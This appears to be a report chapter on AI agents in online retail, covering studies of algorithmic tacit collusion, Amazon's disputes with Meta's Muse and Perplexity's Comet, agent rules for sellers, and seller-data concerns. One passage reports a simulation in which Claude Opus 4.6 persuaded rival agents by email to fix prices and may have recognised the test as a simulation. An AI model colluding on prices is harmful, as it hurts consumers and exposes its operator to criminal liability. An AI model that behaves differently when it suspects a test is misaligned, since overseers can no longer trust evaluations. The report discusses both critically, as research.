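Shop experiments with a single agent don't show what happens when rival sellers also automate. The sellers' programs could drive prices down, as in the bottle seller's price war, or keep them too high because each program has learned that rivals retaliate against price cuts. Economists call the second outcome tacit collusion because the sellers never make an agreement.

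In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market with two simple learning programs. Each program set its price based on recent prices and gradually learned which choices brought the most profit. Both learned to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. If one cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and then both gradually returned to the higher level.

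The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full cooperation would have brought. If competition gave each seller $100 a day and full cooperation gave each $200, each would have earned about $170 to $190. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far longer than a seller could wait.

Language models don't need that long, because their training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Again, the agents settled above the competitive price without communicating.

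Small changes in the instructions clearly affected prices. One version told the agents not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that lower prices usually sell more goods. Prices were too high in both, but higher in the first, where the agents' notes showed more concern about starting a price war. Neither version mentioned collusion. A seller who tells a workflow to "stay competitive without giving away too much profit" may be pushing it toward higher prices without knowing.

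Evidence suggests that these results also occur outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted it.

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) found a different pattern on Amazon itself, using data from sellers who repriced automatically. Many programs undercut the cheapest rival, which drove prices down. Some sellers then added a rule that raised their price again at set times, often at night. Rivals' programs, set to stay just below that price, raised theirs too. In the bottle example, a seller could end a price war of five-cent cuts by raising its price from $20 back to $25 at 2 a.m., and the rival's software would automatically move to $24.95.

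Guardrails do little to prevent this. A price floor doesn't stop prices from rising. A low ceiling would help, but sellers have little reason to set one because shoppers pay the higher prices. Competition gives better protection, since Amazon's store often has more than two sellers of similar goods, and a new one can enter and charge less. But if many rivals rely on Seller Assistant, their prices will come from the same underlying models, as they did in the GPT-4 experiment. Amazon doesn't appear to have published any tests of this.

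The agents in those experiments couldn't talk to each other, but in a competitive version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents ran vending machines in the same place and could exchange emails. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices, including $2.50 for standard items, and wrote approvingly that the plan had worked. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real business.

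In a real business, sending that email could be a crime. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. They had agreed on prices and used software to keep to them. Sellers whose software reaches high prices without any agreement are harder to prosecute, but a message from one seller's assistant to another's proposing a price could look very much like an attempt to reach an agreement. A seller who connects an email account and Amazon's pricing tools to Claude gives it the same two abilities the simulated agent used. Requiring approval for every outgoing email is a simple precaution.

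## Which AI agents Amazon lets in, and why

On Sunday 20 September 2026, three days before it opened seller accounts to Claude, Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent Muse from its store. The next day it filed new accusations against Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser can shop there. Amazon's treatment of these agents seems to depend on whom they work for. Muse and Perplexity's browser buy things for shoppers, while the plugin helps sellers run their accounts.

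### The block on Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September as an assistant that finishes tasks such as booking a flight or buying a gift. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* explains that Muse works on its own cloud computer, with its own web browser, and pays with a card number created for each purchase. Muse asks the user before spending money.

Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the store's Conditions of Use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

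Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect each business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. Amazon also complained that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.

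Meta didn't answer reporters' questions about the block, but it had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because these go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, since Amazon objects to login details being stored and Meta's answer is about who can read them. A shopper's risk then depends on how well Meta protects the storage.

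Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*, expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, because most people who use agents for shopping still only research products with them. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### The case against Perplexity

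SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon's dispute with Perplexity dates to about late 2024, when Amazon asked the company to stop using AI agents in Amazon's store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. Comet can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as the user who sends it and called Amazon's position gatekeeping, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

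In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, prohibits access without authorisation. The district judge had found that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The appeals judges found that the customer entered them and that Comet was only a tool. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, explain that Comet's design was part of the reason. The customer's device sent Perplexity what was on the screen and received instructions on what to do next.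 Perplexity's servers didn't connect directly to Amazon's.

The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief making this argument, called the conclusion legally and technically right. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" in a filing covered by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's August opinion, in which he warned that banning Comet would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

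The ruling settled only whether Comet could keep shopping during the lawsuit. The judges left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract, and Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September relies on contract law. Constantin reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If that statement concerned how Comet connects to Amazon, the contradiction could weaken part of the reasoning behind the August ruling. No decision on the new complaint has turned up.

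Muse may have less protection from the hacking law than Comet does. Comet's requests pass through the customer's device, which helped Perplexity, but Muse browses from a computer in the cloud. A court could still decide that the customer is the one shopping. Amazon has so far blocked Muse by technical means and cited its terms of use, neither of which requires it to win that argument first.

### What Amazon's rules require

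Shoppers and sellers agree to different contracts with Amazon, and both now cover AI agents. The Conditions of Use apply to the store. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, these conditions require an agent to identify itself in its request headers, the technical details a browser sends with each page request. They also forbid agents from imitating humans or bypassing bot-detection tests, and allow Amazon to block agents.

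Requiring agents to identify themselves gives Amazon the means to refuse them entry. Amazon can immediately block an agent that identifies itself, while one that looks like an ordinary browser may get through. Agents' makers therefore have little reason to comply unless they expect Amazon to let their agents stay. But if Amazon can't tell an agent from a person, it can't limit what the agent does or trace a faulty order to it.

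The rules for sellers are in the Business Solutions Agreement, the contract they accept in order to sell. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announced a new Agent Policy, which requires any AI agent that uses Amazon's services to identify itself as automated, follow the policy at all times and stop if Amazon asks. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform* has a misleading title, since the rules it describes allow agents that meet certain conditions.

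One seller asked whether the policy covers ordinary software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers. Another asked about a service that claims refunds for stock lost in Amazon's warehouses. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) found no official answer to the refund question, and notes that the announcement doesn't say how much automation makes a program an "agent".

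EcomCrew tells sellers that the makers of their tools are responsible for complying. That may be true of the technical work, but the seller signed the agreement. A seller whose repricing software breaks the rules could lose the software overnight and have to set hundreds of prices by hand. With a single email, the seller can ask the software firm to confirm in writing that it complies.

The same update bars the use of Amazon's materials to train or improve AI models. If a seller on a consumer Claude plan has allowed Anthropic to train on chats, an Amazon sales report pasted into a chat might become training data. Whether that breaks the agreement depends on how Amazon defines its materials, but the seller can avoid the issue by turning off training.

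### Agents that buy and agents that sell

The plugin meets Amazon's conditions by design. The seller signs in through Amazon, which knows that Claude is making the requests and can cancel Claude's access at any time. Muse and Comet, by contrast, use pages built for people and don't need Amazon to provide a connection.

| Software | Works for | How it reaches Amazon | Amazon's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
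| Claude with the plugin | Sellers | A connection Amazon provides | Allowed, in beta |
| Other firms' seller connectors | Sellers | Selling Partner API | Allowed, with fees and conditions |
| Comet | Shoppers | The shopper's own browser | Lawsuit |
| Muse | Shoppers | A browser in the cloud | Blocked |
| AI companies' crawlers | AI companies | Public product pages | Many told to stay out |

The crawlers in the last row are programs that read web pages in bulk to train models or answer questions. Websites list the crawlers they want to keep out in a public file called robots.txt, which works only if the crawler follows it. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reports that Amazon added six AI crawlers to its file that summer. In November 2025, Amazon added two more from OpenAI, including the one ChatGPT uses to look up live information. OpenAI's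 researchers estimated that these two help answer about 50 million shopping questions a day, according to Modern Retail (2025).

Money gives Amazon another reason to treat shoppers' agents differently. Take the bottle seller from earlier sections, who pays Amazon $3.75 in commission and $5 for fulfilment on each $25 sale. Suppose the seller also advertises at 30 cents a click, and one click in ten leads to a purchase. Each sale that comes through an advertisement then brings Amazon another $3:

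$3.75 commission + $5.00 fulfilment + $3.00 advertising = $11.75

If a shopper tells Muse to buy that bottle and Muse goes straight to it, Amazon still collects $8.75 but loses the $3. The seller keeps the $3, so sellers might welcome the agents that Amazon turns away. Sellers might also lose sales, because an agent can compare a dozen shops in the time a person takes to open one page.

SiliconANGLE suggests that advertising may be the real reason for the dispute with Perplexity. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* explains Amazon's own, narrower argument that when AI agents load pages with advertisements, Amazon has to filter out those views before it charges advertisers. The cost of filtering falls if agents identify themselves, but it would be small compared with the advertising Amazon would lose if many customers stopped looking at the pages.

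An agent that works for a seller poses no such threat, since any extra stock or advertising it recommends brings Amazon more fees. Amazon doesn't charge sellers for looking at their dashboards, so it would lose no revenue if, as Westmoreland hopes, they "never have to log into Seller Central." Amazon has no comparable reason to want shoppers to stop visiting its store.

Amazon also wants shoppers to use its own shopping assistant. In May 2026, it put Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus, into the store's search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The company credited Rufus with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025. Amazon has been losing ground as a place to search for products. In a February 2026 survey described in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, 71% of American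 adults online had used Google to search for products in the past month, and 54% had used Amazon.

Amazon's treatment of other shops makes its stated principle harder to take at face value. Its Shop Direct feature shows customers products from other businesses' websites that Amazon doesn't carry. One seller, commenting under the notice about the Agent Policy, complained that Amazon does this against the wishes of sellers and brands. In March 2026 Amazon began accepting product lists from merchants who want to take part, which is closer to the consent it asks of Meta.

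The security concerns may still be valid. Prompt injection threatens shopping agents too, and a hijacked agent with a customer's login and a means of payment could do real harm. But a company worried only about security could publish a test for shopping agents and admit those that pass, and Amazon hasn't announced such a test.

### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon also has a financial reason to favour Claude. By November 2024 it had announced $8 billion of investment in Anthropic, a figure now best read as a minimum. Anthropic is a large customer of AWS, which rents it computing power and sells access to Claude through Bedrock. When a seller subscribes to Claude to use the plugin, Amazon gains a little as both an investor and a supplier. Amazon owns Quick, the only other assistant at launch.

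The investment doesn't give Anthropic free access to Amazon. PPC Land cites September 2025 research showing that Amazon's robots.txt file blocked crawlers from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Other companies' business ties to Amazon don't guarantee access either. Constantin describes Amazon and Meta as business partners, and Forrester calls Amazon and OpenAI a "power couple" in shopping, but the plugin launched without support for ChatGPT.

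Amazon may also have started with Claude for a practical reason. Seller Assistant already runs on Claude models, so Amazon's engineers know how they handle sellers' questions and which mistakes they make. Starting with a less familiar model would probably have been slower. Both this familiarity and the investment gave Amazon a reason to choose Claude, so the launch alone can't show how much each counted. How soon Amazon adds other assistants will be better evidence. The investment will look more important if ChatGPT and Gemini are still missing in a year, but if they follow within a few months, Claude simply came first.

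### Chosen assistants or an open standard

The plugin very probably uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that doesn't require Amazon to accept every assistant that follows it. Amazon decides which assistants can connect to its server, so it can limit the plugin to Claude and Amazon Quick.

A short list helps sellers because Amazon can test each assistant before it can change real prices, and knows whom to contact when something goes wrong. With an open connection, a seller might approve a poorly made assistant that nobody had checked. But the list also lets Amazon decide which AI companies get its sellers as customers. A seller who has spent a year setting up ChatGPT has to wait, pay another firm for a connector, or switch assistants.

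Through connectors from Airbyte and similar firms, sellers can use almost any assistant, including ones the plugin doesn't support, provided that a developer has registered with Amazon and follows its rules. But Amazon offers its own plugin at no stated fee, so its choice of which assistants to support matters for competition as well as convenience.

Shopify's business depends on merchants in a different way from Amazon's. It earns money from subscriptions and payment processing, so a sale to an AI agent is worth about as much to it as a sale to a person. It also lets merchants authorise outside apps to read and change their products and orders, much as Amazon does through the Selling Partner API.

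Amazon and Shopify differ more on the buying side. Muse connects directly to Shopify, which PPC Land describes as more permissive towards bots than Amazon. In January 2026 Shopify and Google also announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets shopping agents find products and complete purchases. But in 2025 Shopify added a notice to its merchants' sites telling agents not to complete a payment without a person's final review.

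This means a customer's agent can buy the bottle from the seller's own Shopify site but not from the seller's Amazon listing. The seller didn't choose this and can't change it. So far the seller loses few sales, because few people let agents buy for them. If more people do, sellers will have a stronger reason to keep a shop outside Amazon.

### Bringing rival stores into Seller Central

In the same week, on 24 September, Amazon announced tools that let sellers manage their eBay, Shopify, TikTok and Walmart sales from Seller Central, Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales*. Amazon says more than 95% of its independent sellers already sell in more than one place.

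*Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart* (Morton, 2026) describes how the tools work. The seller connects an outside account, imports its listings and links each one to the matching product on Amazon. The seller can then edit a description once, and Amazon reformats it for the other sites. Orders from every connected shop appear on one page. Reports combine sales, advertising costs and visitor numbers, so the seller can see which channel earns the most. The tools cost nothing extra and are reaching American sellers gradually, with more features and channels to follow.

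Amazon wants Seller Central to become "the single place where independent sellers manage their entire business", while Westmoreland hopes sellers will never have to log in to it. Both are possible if Seller Central is mainly a store of data and controls rather than a website. A seller could connect Shopify to Seller Central and then ask Claude about both without opening either. Amazon hasn't said whether the plugin will include sales from other channels, but that would be a natural next step.

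Amazon can also earn money from sales made elsewhere. In its example, an order arrives from Shopify, the seller chooses Amazon to deliver it, and the tracking number goes back to Shopify automatically. The customer might have bought through Muse, an agent that Amazon bars from its store, and Amazon would still pack the order and collect a delivery fee.

### What Amazon can now see

The research firm Marketplace Pulse, whose analysis Morton cites, points out that Amazon has long monitored what its sellers charge on other sites. When sellers connect their accounts on those sites, Amazon can also see how much they sell there.

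A competitor can learn more from a seller's sales volume than from its prices. Suppose the bottle seller charges $23 on Shopify and sells 12 bottles a day there, along with 40 steel lunchboxes a day that it doesn't sell on Amazon. Anyone can look up both prices, but only the seller and Shopify know that the lunchbox sells better. Once the accounts are connected, Amazon could know this too, and its retail business might want to sell a similar lunchbox.

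Amazon promises not to share a seller's data with other sellers or use it "to inform Amazon's retail business decisions". This is more specific than its promise about Seller Assistant, which covers only sharing outside the company. Sellers choose which channels to connect and which data to share, and can disconnect at any time.

The wording still leaves room for other uses, because it doesn't explicitly cover decisions about seller fees, advertising or delivery services, which aren't obviously part of the "retail business". Amazon could perhaps use the lunchbox figures to offer the seller cheaper delivery, or to judge how much of a fee increase sellers with busy Shopify sites would tolerate. Sellers can't check how Amazon uses the data.

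European regulators have examined this conflict of interest before. In 2019 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon used independent sellers' confidential data to help its own retail business. The data included units ordered and shipped, sellers' revenue, visits to their offers and past performance. In December 2022 Amazon settled the case without a fine by making binding commitments, including a five-year promise not to use sellers' non-public marketplace data in its competing retail business. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Amazon's store since 2024, contains a similar ban.

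These protections apply in Europe, but the plugin and the multichannel tools both started in the United States, so American sellers rely mainly on Amazon's own promise. That promise has some force because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead people about how they use data. But someone would first have to find out that Amazon had broken it.

The FTC and a group of states filed an antitrust suit against Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere by making their products harder to find. They also allege that sellers effectively have to buy Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, its membership programme with fast delivery. Amazon denies both claims. A judge let the main claims proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027.

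If the FTC is right about prices, the bottle seller's $23 offer on Shopify could already be hurting sales of the $25 bottle on Amazon. Connecting the accounts would make little difference to that, because the Shopify price is public, but it would give Amazon the seller's sales figures. A seller who mainly wants to save time on orders could connect only the channels that sell the same products as on Amazon, and leave out those with products Amazon doesn't yet know about. It would be wise to decide this before connecting anything, because when Amazon promises that sellers can disconnect, it doesn't say whether it deletes the figures it has already collected.
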